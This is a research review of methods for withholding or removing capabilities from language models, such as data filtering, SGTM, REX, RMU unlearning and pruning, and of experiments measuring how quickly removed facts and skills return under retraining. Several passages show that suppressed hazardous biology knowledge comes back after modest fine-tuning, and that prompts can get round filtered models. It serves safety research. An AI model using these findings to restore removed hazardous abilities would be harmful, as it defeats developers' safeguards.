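The ratio of 0.60 isn't comparable to the slowdown of 7,000, because Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test set. A virology paper is mostly ordinary English, which a model can predict without knowing any virology. When Roland and colleagues looked at single tokens, they found the damage concentrated in a few technical terms.

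### How hard the missing subject is to teach

Models trained without a subject can still learn it later. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models until the models predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. For comparison, they included a model that had learned biology and then had it removed with the unlearning method RMU.

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
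| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Retraining took seven times as long to restore biology skills after SGTM as after RMU. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may be partly due to the SGTM model being slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues stopped the weakly filtered model's original training early, to match the SGTM model's general performance, the two models were equally good at biology in the later stages of retraining.

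Rathi and Radford ran the same kind of test on medicine. In their largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing loss masking took three times as many. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, which is surprisingly few given how well document filters did on Wikipedia. The model may have learned enough from medical passages in the remaining documents to relearn medicine faster.

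Larger models also needed less retraining relative to their original training, whichever method the researchers used. This ratio fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

### Adding removable experts to a finished model

Filtering, SGTM and GRAM all require a developer to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) describes REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts that the router most favours for hazardous text over general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the copies and general text changes only the original experts, while extra loss terms train the router to route the two kinds of text separately. The developer then deletes the copies and applies RMU to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

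The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5 on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the copies attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |
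| RMU alone | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |

Deleting the copies removes only part of the knowledge, and RMU removes most of the rest. The researchers emphasize the 42.8% figure, which applies to a developer who finishes fine-tuning before deleting the copies. But someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so 63.0% is a better guide to what their fine-tuning might do. Both figures come from training on general instructions that exclude life sciences. Deliberate training on biology would presumably restore more of the knowledge.

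Most of the side effects were in related subjects. Biology and health questions make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in MMLU scores across the three models in the study.

### Bodies of knowledge and skills

Most of these experiments removed knowledge. Medicine, biology, virology and nuclear physics are largely collections of facts, though doctors also need skill to apply them. Cybersecurity involves more skill, but GRAM's module learned it from research papers, and the tests of GRAM and REX did not require a model to attack or defend a computer.

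Spanish is the clearest example of a skill, and SGTM removed it well, but only from a very small model tested on children's stories. Lisp is also a skill, but GRAM's shared weights learned from 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages, so deleting the Lisp module removed only one niche language, not programming in general. Roland and colleagues also measured only how well the model predicted Lisp code, not whether it could write a working program. Other researchers have withheld chess skills and a programming language from training, mainly to study relearning.

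Coding would be a feasible skill to withhold next, since a classifier can easily recognise programs. Zhao and colleagues withheld only standalone programs, but a token filter could also remove code from texts that explain it and leave the explanations. If the resulting model were still good at mathematics, the overlap between the two skills in ordinary models would come from how they were trained, not from what mathematics requires.

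Reasoning is much harder to withhold. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, whereas the ideal filter would find text that makes a model better at medicine. Those two sets of text are nearly the same. But a model might learn to reason from proofs, detective stories or arguments about football, and a filter that caught all of these would leave little to train on. SGTM and GRAM also need some labelled examples to start with. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

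Withholding a skill would be harder to get around than withholding knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could get around their method by putting the missing information into the prompt, as others have found with filtered models. Teaching a model to program within a single prompt would be far more difficult than pasting in a virology paper.

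## How quickly removed skills return

A relearning curve shows how a model's score on a skill rises as the model trains on that skill again. Researchers usually reduce the curve to the amount of training the model needs to reach a chosen score, then compare that amount with a second model's. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that have forgotten a language, uses the term "savings effect" for faster relearning. It counts the training steps needed to reach an arbitrarily chosen accuracy threshold.

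### What the number depends on

Training settings can greatly change how quickly a skill appears to return. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) taught a small chess model a skill it lacked, using three batch sizes. The batch size is the number of sequences the model processes before each change to its weights.

| Sequences per step | Steps needed | Tokens needed | Share of the tokens needed from scratch |
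|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 624 | 20 million | 32% |
| 64 | 95 | 12 million | 11% |
| 256 | 36 | 19 million | 5% |

The model needed about the same number of tokens with the largest batches as with the smallest. The last column shows it learning over six times as efficiently with the largest batches because it is compared with a model that starts from random weights. That model needs six times as many tokens with the largest batches as with the smallest.

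A badly chosen learning rate can also make any model look resistant to relearning, so Lee and colleagues tried ten rates.

How quickly a skill returns also depends on the training data. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that models recovered fastest when retrained on the data they had been made to unlearn, and more slowly when retrained on retained or unrelated text. A skill that stays removed after training on unrelated text may therefore return after training on a few examples of it.

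A model that starts at 40% needs less improvement than one that starts at zero. To allow for this, Marosi and Antal start counting the weaker model's tokens only when it reaches the stronger one's starting score.

The comparison model determines what the experiment measures. Comparing against a model with random weights measures how much all the earlier training helps, including training unrelated to the skill. To test whether any of the skill itself remains, researchers need to compare against an oracle, or another equally capable model that never learned the skill.

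### Chess models that had lost a skill

Marosi and Antal made this second comparison with models they trained on games from the website Lichess, with each move as one token. The skill was replying to check. A player in check has to move the king, block the attack or capture the attacking piece. Check arises in about 7% of positions. Some models never learned the skill because they were trained with loss masking, which left the replies in the games but out of the training targets.

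Other models learned to answer checks and then lost the skill in one of four ways. Two groups gradually forgot it as they kept training without the replies to checks, one for 8 million tokens and the other for 64 million. Gradient ascent trained a third group to predict the replies badly. The fourth group went through misdirection, a procedure like RMU. Marosi and Antal compared models of the same size that predicted the rest of the game about equally well.

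The researchers then put the replies back into the training data and trained each model until it put 60% of its probability on legal moves when in check. Models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as those that had lost it, even when both started from the same score. All four ways of losing the skill had therefore left something in the models that made it easier to relearn.

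When the researchers restored only a tenth of the replies, the difference was even clearer. The never-trained models reached the target in 5 of 13 cases, and the other models reached it in 51 of 52. In 26 of those 51 cases, the model was already at the target when the replies were restored.

#### Recovery without any examples

Some models recovered without seeing a single reply to check in their training targets. To measure this, Marosi and Antal used a score they call competence, which ignores moves that are illegal for other reasons:

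$$q = \frac{P(\text{legal replies})}{P(\text{legal replies}) + P(\text{moves that leave the king in danger})}$$

If a model gives legal replies a total probability of 0.3 and moves that endanger the king 0.2, its competence is 0.6.

Models that had gone through gradient ascent rose to a competence of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps of training on the other moves. The same training changed the competence of never-trained models by less than 0.03. The other moves evidently don't teach this skill in 12 steps, so gradient ascent must have suppressed the ability without removing it from the weights.

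Failing to recover in this way doesn't prove that a skill is gone. Marosi and Antal also trained models on SMILES strings, which describe molecules as lines of text. The skill was writing the digit that closes a ring of atoms. Misdirected models still gave the right digit a probability of only 0.01 to 0.09 after 240 further steps without ring-closing examples. But once those examples returned, the models that had lost the skill reached the target in one to three steps. Never-trained models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens, though with so few steps these ratios are accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5.

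The advantage was much smaller for English grammar. Models with 300 million weights had to choose between pairs such as "is" and "are". Never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as models whose skill had been removed, so in some cases they learned slightly faster. Removal had also worked less well, lowering accuracy only to 61–74%, while the never-trained models scored 50–51%, about the level of guessing. Marosi and Antal conclude that the size of the advantage depends on how much the removal had lowered the skill.

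### Skills the model never had

If a developer never teaches a model a skill, the model needs more training to learn it later than it would to recover a removed skill, but not necessarily much. At the most advanced checkpoint of each training run, the models never trained on chess needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a model with random weights needs to reach the same score.

This figure leaves out 50 preparatory steps, which rebuild the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and contain none of the withheld replies. Counting them raises the figure to 3.1–7.5%, which is still small. The lower range is a better measure of how many examples the skill requires, and the higher range is a better measure of how much training someone would have to run.

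The cost fell steeply as the models improved at the rest of chess:

| Model size | Tokens of training before the replies returned | Steps needed | Share of the tokens needed from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million weights | 77 million | 216 | 24% |
| | 145 million | 95 | 11% |
| | 619 million | 7 | 0.8% |
| 64 million weights | 97 million | 91 | 11% |
| | 193 million | 8 | 0.9% |
| | 644 million | 2 | 0.2% |

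#### Why so few examples are enough

Two training steps are too few to learn chess tactics, but the models had already learned most of what they needed. At its last checkpoint, the never-trained model with 64 million weights put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. It had already learned how the pieces move and which moves people tend to play. Among the legal replies, the move it rated most likely was the one actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% for random choice. Mostly, it had not learned to stop choosing other moves when in check.

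These models might have learned something from the replies, which were still in the text they read. So Marosi and Antal trained more models, using only games in which nobody gives check. At the first check of a new game, the new models ranked the move that was played first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. A model can therefore learn much of a skill from related material even after a filter removes every example of it.

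Retraining a model on one part of a skill may not restore the rest. One model was trained on 3,072 replies to chess checks by a knight, which can't be blocked. Its probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90% on new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking is the only legal reply. A relearning test that covers only one kind of case could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how much of a skill has returned.

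The change to the network needed to restore the skill was also small. Marosi and Antal took the change in weights caused by the returned replies at one checkpoint and added it to later checkpoints of the same model, without any training. In the models with 64 million weights, a change 1.5% the size of the weights raised the probability of legal replies to about 60% at every later checkpoint. The same change had no effect in a model that started from different random weights.

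#### The permuted rule

A trained network might learn anything faster than a random one. To control for this, Marosi and Antal invented a rule that relabels every correct reply using a fixed scramble of the possible moves. Models starting from random weights learn the scrambled rule about as fast as the real one. Training that started from a never-trained chess model took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one.

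This separates the savings into two parts. At the last checkpoint of the smallest model, learning the real rule took 0.8% of the tokens needed from scratch, while learning the scrambled rule took about 10%, or 12.7 times as many as the real rule. General readiness to learn therefore reduced the tokens needed about tenfold, and knowledge of chess reduced them by a further factor of about 13. The factor of 13 may be somewhat too high, because a model that already favours real chess moves has to overcome that tendency before it can learn the scrambled rule.

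#### A low score says little about the cost

A never-trained model's own score is a poor guide to how easily it will learn the skill. Among models that scored close to the minimum, the score put pairs of models in the right order of cost only 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A different measure got 85% right. It is based on an ordinary model of the same size that is equally good at everything else, and asks how far that model's score on the skill is above the target. With the difference *s* in log odds, the cost in chess is roughly

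$$\text{cost} \approx 0.30 \times 10^{-1.12\,s}.$$

Suppose the target is 60%, which means odds of 1.5. If the ordinary model scores 80%, its odds are 4, so *s* = ln(4/1.5) = 0.98 and the never-trained model needs about 2% of the tokens required from scratch. If the ordinary model scores 92%, that share falls to about 0.2%. The share also fell about tenfold for each unit of *s* in ordinary web text, but only fourfold in strings that represent molecules.

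This helps explain why withholding data can seem to work better and worse at the same time. Over one stretch of the chess training, the odds of a legal reply grew fivefold in fully trained models but only 1.5-fold in never-trained ones, so the gap widened even as it became easier to close. Rathi and Radford had seen both trends in medicine as their models grew larger.

An incomplete filter weakens the protection further. If a developer keeps a share *f* of the examples, the model's odds of a legal reply are approximately

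$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1-f) \cdot \text{odds}(0).$$

If a fully trained model has odds of 9 and a never-trained one has odds of 1, the formula predicts that keeping a tenth of the examples gives odds of 1.8, or a score of 64% instead of 50%. The formula worked well for chess but poorly for several other skills, which needed an extra fitted parameter. The leftover examples also speed up later learning. Small chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies needed a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models that had trained on none.

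### Rust in a model with seven billion weights

Rust, a programming language, is closer than chess to the skills that worry developers. Marosi and Antal trained one model with seven billion weights on ordinary text and another on the same text with 97% of the Rust removed. The second model could still learn other programming languages, but it correctly predicted 52% of the tokens that require knowledge of Rust, compared with 76% for the first.

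When training continued on the complete text, the filtered model closed half of its accuracy gap with the unfiltered model after 9.4 million tokens. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens from the start of its training to reach the same accuracy, so the filtered model needed 2.1% as many. The corresponding figures were 3.4% for closing three quarters of the gap and 13% for closing nine tenths.

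The 2.1% is misleadingly low because the filter had let some Rust through. About one token in 450 of the complete text is Rust, so 9.4 million tokens contain roughly 21,000 Rust tokens. The filtered model had already read 259,000 Rust tokens before that. Counting these, it had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy, which is still a substantial saving but far less than fiftyfold.

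The ability to write Rust also returned much more slowly than the ability to predict it. The researchers gave both models 212 programming tasks and checked whether the models' programs compiled, meaning they were valid enough to run.

| Further tokens of training | Filtered model's programs that compiled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% |
| 15.7 million | 19.9% |
| 126 million | 20.0% |
| 252 million | 28.5% |
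| 500 million | 37.4% |

The unfiltered model fell from 44.7% to 41.1% during the same further training. When the filtered model had closed half of the gap in prediction, its ability to write valid programs had hardly changed. Relearning tests that measure only prediction may therefore overstate how quickly a practical skill returns. Both models programmed poorly. The share of the filtered model's programs that passed the tests rose from 3.8% to 6.3%, while the unfiltered model's share stayed at about 7.5%. Each result comes from a single training run.

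Smaller models gave similar results for prediction. Marosi and Antal withheld Rust, Chinese or astronomy from 12 models with 20 to 300 million weights. Eleven closed half of the gap with 1.9–7.5% of the relevant tokens an ordinary model had needed, but only one closed three quarters within the experiment's 300 steps.

### Pruned neurons and their replacements

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early experiment on retraining after pruning, reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained three small models, now very dated, for three epochs (passes through the training data) each to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and zeroed the top half. Then they retrained the models on the same task.

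Pruning lowered the F1 score for finding names from 0.94 to 0.03 in DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights. Two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.92. Neurons that respond strongly to place names had been most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. One surviving neuron had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" before the pruning. It later responded to "Damascus" too, and still responded to some of its old words. Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with a related function are primed to take over, but they warn that the exact relationship is unclear.

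The experiment is good evidence that other neurons can take over a lost function, but weaker evidence that the skill survived the pruning. Retraining lasted two epochs, not much less than the three that originally taught the models the task, and the experiment did not compare them with a model that had never learned it.

The model may have recovered faster after targeted pruning than after random pruning simply because targeted pruning did less damage. Lo and colleagues report a random control only for DistilGPT2. Pruning that model's place-name neurons lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.39, whereas pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22. The task apparently depended less on the selected neurons than on the others.

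### When the damage was permanent

Xu and colleagues studied the effects of making a model forget many things in succession. They made Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, unlearn research abstracts and computer code, then briefly retrained it on the same material. The table shows accuracy after gradient ascent. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

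| Learning rate (millionths) | Requests to forget | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 30 | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 36.1% | 58.7% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The model recovers almost completely in the first two rows, even though it seems ruined before retraining. Only the combination of a high learning rate and 100 requests caused damage that retraining couldn't repair, and it also destroyed the abilities the model was meant to keep. "Permanent" here means that the model didn't recover within a retraining budget no larger than the forget set. A network with random weights presumably couldn't reach the original performance within that budget either.

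Accuracy before retraining was similar in the case that later recovered fully (9.1%) and the one that did not recover at all (0.0%). Xu and colleagues found a clearer difference when they calculated how far the average activations of each layer had moved from their original position. The distance on the forget set was 133 after the permanent damage, compared with about 10 to 12 in the first two rows. In their explanation, a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while most of its internal representations stay intact, whereas large changes in many layers compound one another.

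Xu and colleagues also studied mathematics, using a collection of mathematical problems as the forget set for Qwen2.5-7B and testing the model on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. They report that the internal signs of recoverable and permanent damage were consistent across models, kinds of data and unlearning methods. But they had no well-defined retain set for mathematics, so this part of the study can't show whether a model could permanently lose mathematics and keep its other skills.

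Xu and colleagues came closest to a permanent and selective loss on Yi-6B, with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after retraining on unrelated text. They call this loss "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified, because retraining on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, a considerable side effect.

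### The missing test after ablation

Most of the ablation experiments did not test how quickly removed skills return. These include the coding experiments by Pochinkov and Schoots and by Kum and colleagues, the arithmetic experiments by Yu and Ananiadou and by Zhang and colleagues, and the 2024 and 2025 experiments that switched off language neurons.

Some recent studies retrain pruned models, but with other aims. The closest, *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), pruned Qwen models built for mathematics and code and then fine-tuned them, which clearly improved their performance on both. Models with less pruning usually ended up better, though in the smaller code model the versions with 10% and 15% pruned overtook the one with 5%. This improvement shows that the remaining network can support the skill, but without a never-trained model for comparison, it can't show how much of the skill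 remained after pruning.

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) reports the opposite kind of pruning, which removes experts from a mixture-of-experts model while trying to keep its coding ability. The version with a quarter of its experts left scored 10.3 points lower than the original on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. Training only the router and the shared parts of the network on 1,863 of the original model's answers restored most of the lost ability. This is a reason to doubt that deleting some coding experts would remove coding ability for long.

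Less targeted damage can be harder to repair. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that when developers remove whole layers to make a model smaller, fine-tuning only partly restores its ability to write valid code. The problem was worse when the model had to write a program from a description than when the prompt supplied the first line of the function. But removing layers doesn't target a particular skill, so this result is more like the permanent damage in Yi-6B than the removal of one skill.

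There seems to be no study that zeroes the neurons or weights behind one of these skills, retrains the model and compares it with an equally capable model that never had the skill. The chess models would be an easy place to start, since Marosi and Antal have already trained comparison models that never learned the skill. A researcher could zero the weights that matter most for replies to check, then see whether the model's relearning speed is closer to that of the models that had lost the skill or those that never had it. The researcher should run the test twice, once with the zeroed weights free to change and once with them fixed at zero. If relearning were fast only when the weights could change, the model would probably be rebuilding the old mechanism. Fast relearning in both cases would suggest that other parts of the network can take over.

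## Whether skills return faster than facts

Skills might be quicker to reteach than facts, because practice at multiplying 37 by 24 also helps with 38 by 24, while learning one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. This difference also makes it harder to tell whether a model that regains a skill had kept it all along or learned it again.

### What a held-out test can show

Suppose a model knows the birth years of 1,000 invented people and can multiply two-digit numbers. A developer makes it unlearn both, then retrains it on 800 of the birth years and 800 of the 8,100 possible multiplications. The test uses only people and multiplications that the retraining left out. Here are some invented results, with a second model that never learned either ability before it had the same retraining:

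| Test | Unlearned model | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Other birth years (four choices) | 80% | 25% |
| Other multiplications | 80% | 75% |

The never-trained model can only guess the other birth years, so the unlearned model's 80% must come from knowledge that was still in its weights. An 80% score on multiplication is much weaker evidence that the skill was still there, because a model that had never learned to multiply reached 75% after 800 examples.

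### Facts that return without retraining on them

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this logic. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly forgotten the date should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

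$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the answer to the question, *U*(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned model on some of the facts and tested it on others that nobody could infer from them. They used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a filtered version of WMDP. They filtered WMDP because some of its questions test skills or depend on the same piece of information. For each set, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others.

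The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. To measure how much came back, Deeb and Roger calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

on the held-out questions. The rate was at least 88% for every method and all three sets, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. Most of the facts had therefore been in the weights all along. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the model's knowledge of the years.

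The 88% slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, recovering 88% of that score would mean scoring about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would be about 37 points above chance, compared with 45 for the original, and would have recovered about 81% of the knowledge.

#### Facts from fine-tuning

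Deeb and Roger got a different result with facts they had added themselves. They fine-tuned the model on the birth years of people with randomly generated names, then made it unlearn those years. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, guessing would give a rate of about 25%, so the model recovered very little. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, which confirms that the facts were close to independent.

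Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model facts through fine-tuning and then remove them can make unlearning look more effective than it would on knowledge from the original training.

But a low recovery rate doesn't prove that facts are gone. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some might not restore the rest. To test whether retraining can recover selectively hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught birth years to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore detect selectively suppressed facts, at least in this artificial case.

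Deeb and Roger say their test doesn't cover capabilities. Their example is coding, where it would be hard to find one group of examples that teaches nothing about another.

### Sentence structure matters more than topic

Retraining on some facts can bring back others because it reverses something that the unlearning did to all of them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this shared effect is often the suppression of a form of words. The researchers took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, made it forget ten of the authors, then tried to bring back those ten names with two kinds of retraining.

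For one target question, the model must give the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, who is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The first kind of retraining used different questions on the same topic, such as which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in. The second used the same form of question, but the answer was a different author, born in Taipei.

With all three unlearning methods, questions that had the same structure but asked about other authors restored the forgotten names more effectively than questions on the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the questions with the same structure restored names within a few updates, while those on the same topic restored nothing, even though they contain the forgotten names and some pair them with the right birthplace.

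Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character edits that turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

For instance, "born in 1956" and "born in 1991" have 12 characters each and differ in two, so their similarity is 0.83. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors and 0.23 for the questions on the same topic.

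#### What the unlearning had suppressed

Each answer in this dataset consists of a standard phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and a name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning reduced the probability of the phrase more than that of the name. The model could no longer begin the answer, so it never reached the name. Any question with the same structure could restore the phrase, and the name then followed.

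They tested this explanation by having GPT-4o rewrite the target questions in many ways before the unlearning. The model undergoing unlearning then had to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps, questions about other authors no longer brought the names back. The model also kept more of what it knew about the 190 authors it was supposed to remember.

Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that the topic of the retraining text had the most influence on how much a model recovered. Yoon and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because the retraining sets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the questions about Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

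This explanation suits the fictitious authors well, since their questions are unusually uniform and the model had learned them through fine-tuning. It doesn't fully fit the birth years, which mostly stayed hidden after two of Deeb and Roger's methods even though the retraining used many similar questions. One difference is that Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, so the retraining may not have restored the wording that the unlearning had suppressed.

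The wording of questions can matter even without any retraining. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses two sets of questions about the same claims from research papers, only one of which was used for unlearning. On computer science papers, gradient difference lowered OLMo-3-7B's exact answers from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning and from 89% to 88% on the others, which suggests that it mostly suppressed answers to particular questions and left the claims in the model.

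One exception was negative preference optimization, which also trained on material the model was meant to keep. It lowered Llama 3 8B's rate of exact answers about medical papers from 72% to 27% on the questions the method used and from 56% to 15% on the others. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 65% to 47%, so part of the loss may have been general damage.

### Capitals and verb agreement in the same model

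Marosi and Antal came closest to directly comparing a fact with a skill. They trained two models with seven billion weights on web text, using loss masking to withhold the ability to name a country's capital and the ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. At six points in training, they stopped withholding one or the other. The table shows how much further training each model then needed to learn it, as a share of the tokens an ordinary model needed from the start of training.

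| Training steps before the return | Capitals, first model | Capitals, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,793 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| 8,192 | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| 12,817 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

From the three earlier points, neither model reached the target for capitals before the experiment ended, at about 36% of the ordinary model's tokens. Verb agreement took only 2.7–5.6% at all six points. By this measure, verb agreement needed far fewer tokens than capitals when added early, but slightly more when added at the last point.

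In absolute terms, agreement always took less training, about 2 to 4 million tokens, while the capitals took 18 to 30 million even at the last point. But these totals are a poor guide to how many examples each needs, since ordinary text is full of words like "is" and "was" and seldom names a capital. The targets also differed. For agreement, a model had to prefer the right verb 85% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For capitals, it had to give the right answer 20% of the probability that it spread over 102 possible answers, and the ordinary models reached only 33% and 39%.

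More importantly, the experiment compares how fast models learn a fact and a skill that developers withheld from them. Models may recover removed facts and skills at different speeds from those at which they learn new ones.

#### The tenfold fall in cost

The training needed to add a withheld ability falls about tenfold per unit of log odds in both chess and web text. Web text contains many facts, but its rate comes entirely from verb agreement, which is a skill. The similar rates therefore don't show that skills and facts behave alike.

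The study's other web-text abilities include closing brackets, continuing a count and completing a repeated phrase, which are closer to skills than to facts. The facts are the capitals of countries and the countries that cities belong to. Marosi and Antal did not use the capitals to calculate the rate, but they checked them against a single line fitted to smaller models of chess, web text and molecules. Restoring the capitals took between 0.28 and 1.45 times as much training as the line predicts. This is roughly consistent with the pattern, but three successful returns per model are too few to estimate a separate rate for facts.

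#### Capitals are not isolated facts

The capitals took fewer tokens to learn as training went on, which one wouldn't expect if each capital were unrelated to everything else in the text. Marosi and Antal also tried to teach a scrambled list that gave each country another country's capital. Starting from the last point in training, the scrambled list took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true one, close to the largest factors for the scrambled chess rule. Starting from random weights, it took only 1.3 times as many.

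The models must already have learned something about the true pairs. One likely source is text that names the capital before the country. Marosi and Antal withheld the name of a capital only when it came soon after the name of its country, and the models still learned to name the country of a given city. A model trained on text that places Nairobi in Kenya has far fewer candidates for Kenya's capital.

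How quickly an ability returns may depend less on whether it is a fact or a skill than on how much else the model knows that bears on it. A model can largely work out replies to check in chess from the rest of the game. The capitals are similar because other knowledge supports them, while a random birth year has no such support.

### Which should return first

The best argument that skills return faster than facts is that a few examples can restore a large ability. If a model has truly lost the birth years of 1,000 people, and each could be any of 100 years, retraining has to supply all 1,000 answers, or about 6,600 bits of information. The rules for multiplying are much shorter, and they stay the same however many problems the test contains. A model's other abilities can also help it relearn a skill, as general knowledge of the game did for the chess models.

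The best argument that facts return faster than skills is that unlearning often only suppresses facts. Deeb and Roger recovered facts without including them in the retraining, and a skill can't return with less direct retraining than that, however well it generalizes. A single fact is also small, whereas the experiment with Rust showed that a broad skill such as programming takes a lot of practice.

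Suppressed skills can also return without examples, as the ability to reply to check in chess did after gradient ascent. How fast a suppressed ability returns probably depends mainly on how the method suppressed it. If the ability is actually gone, a narrow skill should need fewer examples to relearn than a long list of unrelated facts, though a broad skill might need more.

The existing experiments can't show whether skills return faster than facts because they differ in too many ways. Lee and colleagues, for instance, used UNDO to make both arithmetic and hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but they used different models and different amounts of damage for the two. None of these studies removed a skill and a set of facts from the same model with the same method and then compared how quickly they returned.

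### A fair comparison

A small model would be enough for a first experiment. The skill could be adding three-digit numbers, which has 810,000 possible questions, so a model trained on a modest sample could not memorize all the answers. The facts could be the birth years of invented people. Both should be in the original training data, since facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove.

The researcher would train three models on the same text, except that the second model's text would leave out the additions and the third's would leave out the birth years. The second and third models would serve as the never-trained comparisons. The researcher would then use the same method to remove addition from one copy of the first model and the birth years from another copy.

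The two removals should be equally deep. Raw scores can't show this, because guessing works better on multiple-choice questions than on sums. A better measure is how far the score has fallen towards that of the never-trained model:

$$D = \frac{S_{full} - S_{removed}}{S_{full} - S_{never}}$$

Suppose the full model scores 90% on both tests, while the never-trained models score 2% on addition and 25% on birth years. A *D* of 0.9 then means lowering the addition score to 10.8% and the birth-year score to 31.5%. The two copies should also be equally good at predicting ordinary text, and both forget sets should use equally varied wording, given what Yoon and colleagues found.

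Next, the researcher would retrain all the models at several learning rates and count the examples that each needs to regain, or gain, half of the lost score. The results might look like this:

| Ability | Examples needed after removal | Examples needed by the never-trained model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100 | 300 | 3-fold |
| Birth years | 400 | 8,000 | 20-fold |

In this invented case, addition returns faster, but the model had kept more of the birth years. The first column of numbers helps estimate how soon a dangerous ability could come back, and the last column shows how much the removal left behind. Both could change with the number of people in the set, so the experiment should include several sizes, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

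The researcher should also test birth years that the retraining left out, as Deeb and Roger did. An equivalent test for a skill needs two parts of the skill where practicing one doesn't improve the other. In chess, for example, practice at answering knight checks doesn't improve blocking. If a model that had unlearned both kinds of reply could block again after training only on knight checks, it must have kept that ability. Addition might not split into such independent parts, and testing the never-trained model would show whether it does.
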